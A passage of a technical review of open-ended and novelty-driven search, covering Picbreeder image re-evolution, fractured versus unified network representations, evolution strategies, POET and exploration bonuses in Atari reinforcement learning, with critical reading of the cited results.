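In the maze and walking experiments, researchers chose a goal and then compared searches that pursued it with searches that did not. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, instead started with pictures that people had already bred on a website with no overall goal. They set these pictures as targets for the evolutionary algorithm that had produced them, and the algorithm failed to find most of them again.

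### Breeding pictures

The website, Picbreeder, ran from 2008 until about 2016. It showed visitors 15 pictures at a time. They chose one or more they liked, and the next screen showed mutated offspring of those pictures. Visitors could publish a picture at any point, and others could then breed from it. By May 2012 the site had more than 8,000 published pictures, according to Woolley's dissertation, *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors* (2012).

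Each picture is the output of a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. The network takes a point's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the point's brightness or colour. Running it at every point produces the picture. Each unit applies a simple function, such as a sine, which repeats, or a Gaussian (a bell curve), which has the same value at x and −x. Any pattern built only on a Gaussian of x therefore has left-right mirror symmetry. Picbreeder used NEAT, so its networks started with about five connections and grew over generations.

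One of the site's best-known pictures is a skull. Its lineage spans 74 generations, and its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Left-right symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, well before anything looked like a skull. The people who selected these ancestors liked them for their own sake. Woolley and Stanley accept that individual users sometimes had goals, so someone who noticed a face emerging could have selected for faces from then on, but nobody started from the first crescent with the aim of making a skull.

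### The same pictures as targets

Woolley and Stanley chose six Picbreeder images of varying complexity as targets. They scored each candidate on the brightness of its 128 × 128 points and on the changes in brightness between neighbouring points. If one of these features differed from the target by x, its error was 1 − e^(−5x). The candidate's score was 1 − E², where E was the average error, and a run succeeded if a candidate scored above 0.75.

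They describe this threshold as an average difference of 5.75% from the target. But by their formula, a score of 0.75 means E is 0.5, which requires an average difference of at least 14%. The 5.75% figure fits only if E is not squared. Either way, a run could succeed without producing an exact copy.

Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations. The population was 150, compared with 15 on Picbreeder, so a full run scored 4.5 million pictures. The table compares the original Picbreeder networks with the re-evolved ones. The figures for the re-evolved networks are averages over successful runs only.

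| Target | Original generations | Re-evolved generations | Original size | Re-evolved size | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 3,774 | 6 functions, 5 connections | 19.5 functions, 23.4 connections | 14 of 20 |
| Crescent | 12 | 3,500 | 7 functions, 7 connections | 20.3 functions, 26.4 connections | 11 of 20 |
| Eye | 12 | 4,840 | 10 functions, 16 connections | 18 functions, 24 connections | 1 of 20 |
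| Warp | 5 | – | 9 functions, 12 connections | – | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | – | 25 functions, 75 connections | – | none |
| Skull | 74 | – | 23 functions, 57 connections | – | none |

The failure on Warp is surprising because a Picbreeder user had found that picture in five generations, and its network has only 12 connections. The scoring method did work in one test. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct structure for the Simple picture and evolved only its five weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, with a median of 135 generations. However, they ran this test only on the easiest target.

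The successful networks were also larger than the originals. Woolley and Stanley think this is because the score rewards small improvements to parts of the picture, each of which adds a little more structure, producing a patchwork. This is plausible, but the networks ended up about the same size whatever the target. The ten failed skull networks they display have 22 to 29 connections, about as many as the successful Crescent networks but at most about half as many as the original skull, so they were, if anything, too small. NEAT also had far more generations to add parts to the simple pictures than Picbreeder's users needed to make them, so the extra size could partly reflect the length of the runs.

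### Would a better measure of similarity help?

Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate way of comparing pictures would make these failures worse. In the original Eye's lineage, the pictures from roughly the first seven generations look nothing like an eye. A score that measured resemblance better would rate them even lower, and the search would discard them sooner. In the one run that produced an eye, the intermediate pictures resembled the target, and the run took 4,840 generations, compared with 12 for the original.

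The argument works against scores that measure only resemblance to the finished picture. Scoring the skull's actual ancestors against the skull, instead of relying on how they look, would make the argument stronger. It doesn't rule out other objectives, such as one that rewards symmetry before likeness, though the designer would need to know that symmetry was a useful stepping stone. Another option is to change which candidates the search keeps. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2019 in which adding quality-diversity search helped evolution reach Picbreeder pictures set as targets.

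### Reaching this picture or reaching some picture

Comparing the targeted runs to Picbreeder's success is problematic because Picbreeder's users only had to produce something they liked. An enormous number of pictures other than this skull would have done just as well.

Suppose, for illustration, that users could have ended up with any of a billion interesting pictures, all equally likely, and that they published 8,000 different ones. A second Picbreeder, started from scratch, would almost certainly yield interesting pictures, but the chance that they included the skull would be only about eight in a million. All 20 targeted runs failed, but that result is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 14% per run. The experiment therefore can't show that aiming at the skull made it harder to reach. For the Simple and Crescent pictures, aiming almost certainly helped, because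 an undirected search would rarely match either one.

Woolley and Stanley note that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. They argue from this that the original discovery didn't depend on human foresight. But the same difficulty also suggests that anyone breeding pictures is very unlikely to produce the skull, with or without a target.

In reply to the objection that NEAT found the skull only once, they say they think an algorithm should get credit for consistently producing interesting things, not for how often it finds a single picture. Picbreeder also produced cars, dolphins, butterflies, planets and penguins. They add that natural evolution has never produced the same organism in separate lineages either.

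That is a good reason to judge some searches by the range of what they find, and by that standard Picbreeder did very well. Earle and colleagues have records of 9,758 published pictures and report that sessions averaged 22 generations. If each picture came from one session, users looked at roughly 3.2 million pictures in total, fewer than one full targeted run evaluated. But the reply answers a different question, and it gives someone who needs a skull no reason to stop aiming for one.

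The evidence still supports the narrower conclusion that NEAT can get from a simple network to the skull through a fairly short series of small changes, but that selection for likeness to the skull did not find that route, or any other, in 20 long runs.

### Gradient descent draws the skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) set the skull as a target for gradient descent and got a copy that looks identical. Training minimised the mean squared error in colour over 256 × 256 points and took 100,000 steps.

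Before training, Kumar and colleagues had to change the skull network's structure, because NEAT builds irregular networks in which a connection can skip over several others. They arranged the network's units into layers and added units that pass a value along unchanged wherever a connection had skipped a layer. With the original weights, the new network performs exactly the same computation as the evolved one. They then replaced all the weights with random ones and trained every connection between neighbouring layers, including many that the evolved network didn't have.

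All three attempts to train NEAT's original irregular network got stuck at poor pictures. Both structures have weights that draw the skull perfectly, but training needed the extra connections to reach them.

This success limits what Woolley and Stanley's failures show about targets in general. Mean squared error is a crude measure of likeness that does not reward useful ancestors, but it was enough for gradient descent to succeed on the denser network. The network's pictures looked more and more like the skull during training. As with the earlier test functions, whether the objective misleads depends on the search method and on how the candidates are built.

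### Two ways to draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues were more interested in how the two networks produce the skull. Each unit of a CPPN has a value at every point in the image, so the unit's output can also be displayed as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures are orderly. Symmetry appears in the early layers, and some units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are mostly irregular patches and are not symmetric until the final layer.

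They call the trained network's organisation a **fractured entangled representation**. It is fractured because separate parts of the network compute things that a single shared computation could produce, such as the two sides of a symmetric face. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a **unified factored representation**, which computes each regularity once, reuses it, and keeps independent features separate.

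Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a simpler example, the V-shaped function y = |x|. A network can compute it as k × (max(0, x) + max(0, −x)), with k = 1. Changing the single weight k makes both arms of the V steeper or shallower together. A network that has fitted each arm separately can produce the same V over the training range, but changing one of its weights will usually alter only part of it.

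Kumar and colleagues tested the skull networks in a similar way, with weight sweeps, varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, similar changes smear and distort the skull. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem from side to side.

Readers have to judge much of this by eye. Kumar and colleagues chose the displayed sweeps to show both methods at their best while remaining representative, and they published the full set. Since meaningful changes may not correspond to single weights, they also checked whether the trained network had order that single-weight sweeps had missed. Sweeps in random directions still changed the evolved skull coherently and distorted the trained one. Networks built from a more standard type of unit had similarly disorganised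 internal pictures.

The loss can't distinguish these two networks, because it depends only on their outputs, which match. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point in causal terms: two representations can agree on everything observed and still respond differently to an intervention. A weight sweep is such an intervention.

### What could have caused the difference?

Kumar and colleagues don't blame gradient descent alone, because the processes that produced the two skulls differed in much more than whether they had a target.

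- The evolved lineage found symmetry first and built the skull on top of it, whereas the trained network learned both sides of the face at once.
- People chose the ancestors, and people tend to like symmetry and other regular patterns.
- NEAT began with a tiny network and added to it, while gradient descent began with a full-sized network and random weights.
- The training data consisted of a single picture. A network trained on many different skulls might learn that they are all symmetric.

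Human selection could also favour orderly networks indirectly. Picbreeder's users chose among a picture's offspring, so a picture would be poor to breed from if mutations usually ruined it. Over many generations, this favours networks in which small changes produce appealing new pictures. A loss for copying one fixed picture doesn't create this pressure.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the lack of a target matters more than NEAT, because NEAT produced oversized networks when Woolley and Stanley gave it targets. But size is weak evidence of fracture, especially after such long runs. Weight sweeps on the re-evolved Crescents would be a better test. The original and re-evolved Crescents both came from NEAT and show nearly the same picture, so comparing them would come much closer to isolating the target's effect.

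The extension to large language models is more speculative. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They interpret this as a sign that GPT-3 used separate mechanisms for the same arithmetic. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, which could mean that it had one general mechanism or that it had several that covered more cases. They acknowledge that GPT-4's answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

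### Replacing the users with AI models

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder, replacing the people with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. In each session, a model saw 100 published pictures, chose one to breed from or started afresh, and selected parents from 15 pictures at a time. After 20 generations it published one picture. Separate copies of the model rated the collection. Most experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2,000 sessions per run and six runs of each version.

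The researchers used other AI models to measure the collections. For each of 1,824 object names, object match is how closely the best picture in the collection fits the name. The two spread scores measure how much the pictures differ in appearance and in the meaning of their captions. In one version, each session began with one of 1,000 short personality descriptions, such as a taste for swirling whirlpools.

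| Who chose the pictures | Object match | Spread in appearance | Spread in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the original site | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Model, no personality | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

Without personalities, the model's collections were hardly more varied than random ones. It kept reusing the same forms and published many near-copies. Personalities brought the scores close to the human ones, but 10–20% of the pictures were noisy patterns with no recognisable subject. Earle and colleagues suspect that the models used for scoring overrated these pictures, and still think the human collection looks better than any of the others.

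The search still had a goal, though a much looser one than matching one skull. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary from the company where several of the researchers work, emphasises that the agents had no target image and no explicit definition of progress. But the instructions in the paper told them to evolve pictures resembling familiar real-world objects.

One of the models bred a rough skull. Earle and colleagues varied each weight in the network that drew it and displayed the weights that changed the picture most. The changes were fairly smooth, and most of the results still looked like skulls, so this network was less fractured than the one Kumar and colleagues had trained. However, no weight cleanly opened the mouth or closed an eye, as some weights did in the human-bred network.

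This skull falls between the other two, which suggests that an orderly network doesn't require human breeders. But Earle and colleagues point out that it also came from NEAT and was a different, cruder picture, so it can't show that the missing target was the cause. There is also only one such skull.

### Does the inner difference matter?

Lehman and Stanley tested whether the internal difference between two networks that draw the same skull affects later learning. They trained networks on one region of a picture, changing it in small steps toward a variation, such as an open mouth, and then back to the original. After each cycle, they measured the damage to the rest of the picture. Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

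Over 30 cycles on four such tasks, the Picbreeder networks suffered less damage than gradient-trained copies, even though Lehman and Stanley had searched for the training settings that helped the copies most. In a fifth task, which added an arbitrary X to one side of the skull, all the networks forgot badly, so the Picbreeder networks' advantage depends on whether the change suits their existing organisation.

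The first four tasks favoured the Picbreeder networks, because the variations came from sweeping those networks' own weights. Lehman and Stanley therefore used an image-editing model to make two new variations of the skull. The Picbreeder network still forgot less, although they say not every target they tried worked equally well. They also trained fresh networks to imitate the internal organisation of the Picbreeder ones. These forgot less than ordinary copies but more than the originals, which suggests that the organisation itself helps, whatever process produced it. Lehman and Stanley helped propose the original hypothesis, so an independent test would be valuable.

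Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a group that again includes Lehman and Stanley, found a way to get more orderly networks while keeping both gradient descent and the target. They trained a network to draw the Picbreeder butterfly with a loss in two parts:

total loss = error in the picture + λ × error in compressing the inner patterns.

A second network supplies the last term. It compresses each unit's pattern into a few numbers and then rebuilds it, which is easier when the pattern is regular. The setting λ controls how much this term counts. The resulting network drew almost the same butterfly as one trained in the ordinary way, but its inner patterns followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely.

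The improvement in the butterfly is again judged by eye. For a numerical test, Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on division modulo 97. With their method, it needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve problems it hadn't seen, comparing the medians of eight runs.

Kumar and colleagues had suggested that only an open-ended search like Picbreeder's might produce such orderly networks. The butterfly is evidence against this, because gradient descent reached a fixed target and still produced a fairly orderly network. It can do so provided that something besides the output influences how the network computes it.

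## Do evolved networks escape traps that catch gradient-based reinforcement learning?

Most of the evolved networks in the maze and picture experiments had no more than a few hundred connections, whereas networks that learn to play video games have millions. In 2017, researchers at Uber AI Labs tested whether evolution works at that size and whether it avoids traps that catch gradient-based learning. In their deceptive maze, a genetic algorithm reached the goal only when it selected for novelty. When it selected for reward, it got stuck in the same dead end as a standard gradient-based method.

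### A genetic algorithm with four million weights

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a very simple genetic algorithm. In each generation, it scored every network, kept a small group of the best as parents, and made children by copying a random parent and adding a little random noise to every weight. It also kept the best network unchanged, and it did not use crossover. The largest networks had over four million weights, and many researchers had assumed that such a simple algorithm would fail at that scale.

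Such and colleagues compared the genetic algorithm with DQN, A3C and evolution strategies on 13 Atari video games. DQN trains a network by gradient descent to predict how much future reward each action will bring. A3C is a policy gradient method, which adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Evolution strategies, despite the name, also follow a kind of gradient. The genetic algorithm scored higher than each of these on six of the 13 games, though DQN had trained on a fifth as many frames.

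These wins are weak evidence that evolution escapes traps, because random search also won on some games. Random search, which generates networks and keeps the best one, beat DQN on three games and A3C on six. On Frostbite, it scored 1,164, compared with 797 for DQN and 4,536 for the genetic algorithm. Such and colleagues suggest that some of these games are easier than they look and that gradient-based methods do badly on them for some other reason. The reason could be local optima, but it could also be noisy gradient estimates. The genetic algorithm also struggled to teach a simulated humanoid to walk, taking about 15 times as long as evolution strategies and producing a slightly worse result.

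### Evolution strategies climb a smoothed objective

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, kept a single list of weights, θ, instead of a population of separate parents. At each step, the algorithm makes n noisy copies of the network, θ + σε₁ to θ + σεₙ, where each ε is a list of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. It measures the total reward F of each copy and then updates the weights:

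θ_new = θ + α × (1/(nσ)) × [F(θ + σε₁)ε₁ + … + F(θ + σεₙ)εₙ].

Here α is the step size. Copies that score well pull θ toward themselves more strongly than copies that score badly.

This sum estimates a gradient, though not quite the gradient of F. Let J(θ) be the average reward of all the noisy copies around θ. Moving θ slightly moves the whole cloud of copies, so copies on the leading side become more common and copies on the trailing side less common. For Gaussian noise, the relative change is ε/σ for each unit that θ moves, which gives

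gradient of J(θ) = average of F(θ + σε) × ε/σ.

J blurs F by replacing each point's score with an average over its neighbourhood. Since ε averages to zero, subtracting F(θ) from every score leaves the result unchanged. Each term is then the change in reward from a random nudge, multiplied by that nudge, which roughly measures the slope.

This can go wrong on the two-valley loss from the beginning of the report, L(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w. At w = 0.5 with σ = 0.1, one pair of nudges, up and down by 0.1, gives losses of 0.59 at w = 0.6 and 0.83 at w = 0.4. The formula then estimates the slope of the reward (the negative of the loss) as 1.18, close to the true value of 1.2. The update increases w, which moves it toward the poorer valley, as gradient descent did.

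More noise can remove the trap. With noise of size σ, the blurred loss is w⁴ − (2 − 6σ²)w² + 0.3w plus a constant, and the poorer valley disappears once σ exceeds about 0.47. At σ = 0.5, the only minimum is near w = −0.61, on the correct side of the ridge, and gradually reducing the noise would bring the search to the global optimum near −1.04. So evolution strategies can escape traps that are narrow compared with the noise. In a large network, however, noise that big would usually ruin every copy, and blurring doesn't remove a wide trap.

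Salimans and colleagues found that evolution strategies explored differently from a policy gradient method. Humanoids trained with evolution strategies learned a variety of gaits, including walking sideways and backwards, which the policy gradient method never produced. This variety is useful, but it doesn't show that evolution strategies can leave a poor solution once they have settled on it.

### The maze seen from above

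To test deception directly, Such and colleagues adapted Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, in which moving straight toward the goal leads into dead ends. The network received an 84 × 84 pixel overhead image of the maze and had 400 time steps to steer the robot. Evolutionary runs used the robot's final distance from the goal as the reward. The gradient-based methods, DQN and A2C (a close relative of A3C), received a reward at every step for getting closer, which gave them more information but was just as deceptive.

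| Method | What it pursued | Where it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Novelty | The goal |
| Genetic algorithm | Reward | Trap 2, a dead end |
| DQN | Reward | Trap 2 |
| A2C | Reward | Stuck elsewhere, after often visiting Trap 2 |
| Evolution strategies | Reward | Near Trap 1 in 8 of 10 runs, Trap 2 in the other 2 |

The most informative comparison is between the two genetic algorithms, which used the same kind of network, mutation and population of about 20,000. One selected for reward and the other for novelty, which the experimenters measured by the robot's final position, as in the original maze. The difference in performance was highly significant. Neither algorithm used gradients, so avoiding gradients can't be what solved the maze.

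DQN and A2C used only their default exploration methods, so this test did not show the best that gradient-based learning could do. Such and colleagues acknowledge that the two algorithms might have matched novelty search if they had been given additional exploration techniques, such as a novelty bonus.

Evolution strategies failed near Trap 1 for a different reason. The robot has to pass through a narrow corridor there, and Such and colleagues think that blurring the objective made this harder. Blurring can remove a narrow route to the goal as well as a narrow trap. If most noisy copies of a network crash into the walls, their average reward is low, even when a few get further along the corridor than any before. A genetic algorithm can select those few and discard the rest.

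### Adding novelty to evolution strategies

The update formula works with any score, so novelty can easily replace reward. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested three versions. Each scores the noisy copies by a weighted sum of reward and novelty, like the one Cuccu and Gomez used, with w as the weight on reward. NS-ES uses novelty alone (w = 0). NSR-ES weights the two equally. NSRA-ES starts with reward alone, lowers w by 0.05 if 50 generations pass without a new best reward, and raises it when the best reward improves. Reward and novelty have different scales, so the algorithms that mix them first convert each to a ranking.

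They tried these on a simulated humanoid controlled by a network with about 167,000 weights, and measured novelty by where the humanoid ended up. One version of the task let it walk in any direction on open ground. The other rewarded it for the distance it travelled forward, but a small three-sided enclosure stood in front of it. The figures are medians over ten runs, and the two rows use different reward scales.

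| Task | Reward only (ES) | Novelty only (NS-ES) | Equal weights (NSR-ES) | Adaptive (NSRA-ES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 8,099 | 6,011 | 6,757 | 7,923 |
| With the enclosure | 5.3 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |

Agents trained with ordinary evolution strategies walked into the enclosure and stayed there in every run. This confirms that a deceptive objective can trap the method even with a large network. Agents trained only for novelty got around the enclosure but then made slow progress, because they were not rewarded for moving forward. On open ground, giving novelty a fixed weight lowered the score, while adapting the weight lowered it little or not at all.

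The methods also differed in how many networks they kept. The novelty versions each kept five and chose one to update at each step, favouring the more novel ones, whereas ordinary evolution strategies had only one. All the methods ran for the same number of generations, so the novelty versions had no obvious advantage in computation. But with five networks, some could get stuck in a trap while others got around it. Conti and colleagues think that both novelty and having several networks helped, but they did not measure the two effects separately.

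They also ran tests on 12 Atari games. They defined a network's behaviour as the full contents of the game's memory at every time step, though the networks saw only the screen. The table shows the five games on which ordinary evolution strategies seemed to settle on a poor strategy, with published scores for DQN.

| Game | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 872 | 806 | 877 | 906 | 10,564 |
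| Freeway | 31.1 | 22.8 | 32.3 | 32.9 | 31 |
| Frostbite | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 | 1,000 |
| Q*Bert | 1,075 | 1,234 | 1,400 | 1,350 | 11,241 |
| Seaquest | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 | 4,163 |

Seaquest has the clearest trap. The player controls a submarine, and the network trained for reward alone dived to the bottom, shot fish and never came up for air. Surfacing earns fewer points at first but allows a much longer game. Novelty search learned to surface in all five runs, and combining novelty with reward more than doubled the score.

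The adaptive version stayed in the trap because it lowered the weight on reward too slowly. The weight could fall by only 0.05 every 50 generations, so 200 generations were enough to bring it only from 1 to about 0.8. When Conti and colleagues allowed a change every ten generations, the adaptive version did as well as the equal mixture.

Giving equal weight to novelty improved the median on all five of these games, but only slightly on Beam Rider and Freeway. It did not help on any of the other seven games. The score on Zaxxon fell from 9,885 to 6,723, and no version scored any points on Montezuma's Revenge.

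The DQN scores suggest a different conclusion from the maze experiment. On Beam Rider and Q*Bert, DQN scored about eight to twelve times as much as the best version of evolution strategies, using a tenth as many frames. Whatever limited evolution strategies on these games limited gradient-based learning less. Conti and colleagues write that Noisy DQN, a variant with better exploration, beat all their versions of evolution strategies on only three of the 12 games, but the scores in their table show that it did so on five.

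Segal and Sipper (2022), in *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution*, tried a similar adaptive mixture with a genetic algorithm. Their method breeds some children from the most novel networks and the rest from the highest scorers, and it increases the share from novel parents whenever the best score stops improving. This avoids adding reward and novelty into one number. They report that the mixture beat novelty search in most of their tests, generally matched the plain genetic algorithm, and sometimes beat both. However, they used populations of only 51, compared with 20,000 in the image maze.

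### Evolving the obstacle courses too

Novelty search changes what a search selects for, but not the task. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that also changes the task. POET trains two-legged walkers on obstacle courses, starting with flat ground and generating new courses as it goes.

Each course has its own walker, and POET repeats three operations:

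- **Creating courses.** When a walker does well enough, POET makes altered copies of its course, with wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground, for example. It discards copies that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers and prefers those that differ most from earlier courses.
- **Training.** Each walker improves on its own course through evolution strategies.
- **Transfers.** POET regularly tests walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident walker, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

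One transfer shows how a harder task can supply a stepping stone for an easier one. A walker on flat ground had learned to move in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one and scored 349 after further training. Wang and colleagues also trained the original crouching walker separately for 3,000 iterations without transfers, and it reached 309 but never stood up.

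To test whether POET was necessary, the researchers selected courses it had created and solved, and tried to solve them with other methods. A course counted as solved if the walker reached the end with a score of at least 230.

Direct training used evolution strategies on the final course from the start, with five runs on each of five courses. The best score in any run was 39.6. The walkers typically moved forward and then froze in front of an obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still. This reward is deceptive because a walker's first attempts at jumping would usually score worse than not trying.

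A direct curriculum started on flat ground and raised the difficulty in small random steps toward the chosen course whenever the walker did well enough. Walkers trained this way often solved courses in the easiest of the three classes but consistently fell short on the harder two.

POET without transfers created and solved some courses but none in the hardest class. This is the most useful control for identifying what matters because it removes only the transfers. However, Wang and colleagues ran each version only three times. The very small p-value they report for the range of courses covered comes from comparing 3,000 sampled points, which are not independent experiments.

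### Did the controls have equal computation?

Evolved networks escape these traps only in a limited sense. Direct training ran for up to 16,000 steps, twice as many as in an earlier study of the same kind of walker, but Wang and colleagues do not report matching this to POET's budget. They gave the direct curriculum as many training steps as POET had spent on the target course and its direct ancestors, including steps that came through transfers.

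That budget leaves out the branches that turned out not to help, although nobody could have identified them in advance. A full run had up to 25,200 iterations and 20 active courses, or about 504,000 training steps. It also made about 19,000 attempts to replace a walker. If each attempt tested 19 walkers from other courses and gave each one a training step, that adds roughly 360,000 more. It would be unfair to count all of this computation toward one course, because POET solved many courses in each run. But someone who wanted to solve one particular course would have to run the whole search, and could have used the same computation to try many more curricula.

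The choice of courses also favours POET, because the researchers tested the alternatives on courses that POET had already solved. Woolley and Stanley similarly used pictures that people had already bred as targets. The POET experiment doesn't show how often POET would solve a hard course chosen in advance, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a chosen target. A fairer test would fix the courses before any training and give POET and each alternative the same total computation.

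The curriculum was also fairly crude, because it could only make courses harder and never let the walker practise on a different kind of course and come back. The results are good evidence that a single path of steadily rising difficulty can miss useful skills, but a better-designed curriculum might include some of the same detours.

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), by some of the same researchers, suggests that many of the original transfers were not real improvements. About half of the replacement attempts in 2019 had succeeded, but the paper describes the original test as prone to false positives, because a visitor could beat the resident through a lucky score. The new version requires visitors to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a training step. It also judges a course's novelty by whether the walkers rank in an unusual order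 on it, rather than by hand-picked features such as stump height, so the designer no longer has to specify which differences between courses matter.

POET trained its walkers with evolution strategies. Walkers trained by the same method directly on the hard courses froze in front of the obstacles, so the changing courses and the transfers must have let POET's walkers escape. Wang and colleagues note that any reinforcement learning algorithm, including gradient-based ones, could train the walkers instead, though they did not test this.

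### Evolution strategies for language models

Researchers have since applied evolution strategies to networks about a thousand times larger. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) claim the first successful use of the method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and reinforcement learning is the usual method when the training signal is a reward. Qiu and colleagues say their result overturns the widespread belief that evolution strategies could not work at this size.

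*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to train a model to report accurately what it knows. The score for this depends on how the model's answer to a question relates to its separate answer about whether it knows. That is awkward for ordinary gradient training on individual examples, but evolution strategies need only a single score for each noisy copy of the model.

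One of these arguments for the method concerns scale, and the other concerns an objective that is hard to handle with ordinary gradients. Neither is about deception, so success on either count doesn't show that evolution strategies can leave a trap that catches reinforcement learning. The method still averages random changes according to their scores, so a wide enough trap should mislead it in a language model as it did in the humanoid. Testing this would require a reward with a known trap, and the same starting model and amount of computation for both methods.

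## Can a novelty bonus give gradient-based learning what novelty search gives evolution?

In the image maze, Such and colleagues let DQN and A2C explore only by their default methods, and both got stuck. Reinforcement learning researchers often treat weak exploration with a novelty bonus, which is extra reward for reaching unfamiliar or poorly predicted states. At each step the agent learns from the total

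r = e + βi,

where e is the task reward, i is the bonus, and β sets how much the bonus counts. Bonuses have made a large difference in a game where reward is rare. The evidence is much weaker for games where the reward leads the wrong way.

### Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall

DQN explores with a rule called ε-greedy, usually taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) classed seven Atari games with rare rewards as hard to explore with ε-greedy, and two of them became standard tests.

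The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms full of traps. To earn any points, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder to a key. DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The objective is a plateau because almost every policy scores nothing. Random play finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps, but escapes the first room only once every few million.

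In Pitfall, the player runs through a jungle looking for treasure. Treasure is very rare, and hazards such as rolling logs take points away. An agent that moves around without finding treasure therefore scores below zero, and it can improve its score by moving less. Learning from the score can thus lead the agent away from treasure, much as it led the walkers to freeze on POET's obstacle courses.

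### Counting, predicting and distilling

The simplest bonus depends on N, the number of times the agent has visited a state, and equals β/√N. In a video game, however, exactly the same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore estimated N with a density model, which gives each screen a probability based on the screens that came before. Let ρ be a screen's probability, and ρ′ its probability after the model has trained on that screen once more. If the model were simply counting, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens. Solving these equations gives the pseudo-count:

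N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If one more appearance raises a screen's probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, the pseudo-count is about 1. If it raises the probability only to 0.11%, the pseudo-count is about 10.

Another approach is to reward surprise. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced the intrinsic curiosity module, or ICM, in which a network predicts features of the next screen, s′, from the current screen and the agent's action. The bonus is the squared error of that prediction:

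i = ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

Here φ(s′) is the list of features and φ̂(s′) is the prediction. The features come from a network trained to identify which action the agent took between two screens. This training tends to produce features that leave out anything the agent can't influence.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a simpler prediction task, known as RND. A network f with fixed random weights turns each screen s into a list of numbers, and a second network f̂ learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent visits. The bonus is

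i = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖².

The numbers are useful, despite having no meaning in themselves, because f̂ tends to match f on familiar kinds of screen and differ from it on unfamiliar ones.

### How a bonus wears off

Suppose a corridor has 20 positions and β is 0.05, the value Bellemare and colleagues used with DQN. Each walk through the corridor visits every position once, so the bonus for the Nth walk totals 20 × 0.05/√N, or 1/√N.

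| Walk | 1 | 4 | 11 | 12 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus per position | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.0151 | 0.0144 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Bonus for the walk | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.302 | 0.289 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

On a plateau, even a bonus of 0.01 can guide the agent, because no other reward does. But suppose a hazard in the corridor subtracts 0.3 from the agent's reward on every walk. The bonus outweighs this penalty for 11 walks, and from the 12th onward the agent does better to stay out, unless it has already found something valuable at the far end. Doubling β would extend this to 44 walks, since the number grows with the square of β, but it would also give the bonus more influence over everything else the agent does.

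Eleven or even 44 walks are few for a method that learns by small weight changes. Bellemare and colleagues note that DQN learns much more slowly than their density model, so a place can lose its novelty before the agent has learned to reach it reliably. They also tried a bonus proportional to 1/N, which fades faster. After 200 million frames, it did worse than the 1/√N version across 60 games.

### Early scores on the two games

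The table gives mean scores. Bellemare and colleagues trained the A3C agents for 200 million frames. The other agents come from Burda and colleagues, who used about 2 billion frames in most of their experiments. Their surprise bonus works like Pathak's but predicts random features instead of learned ones. PPO is a policy gradient method.

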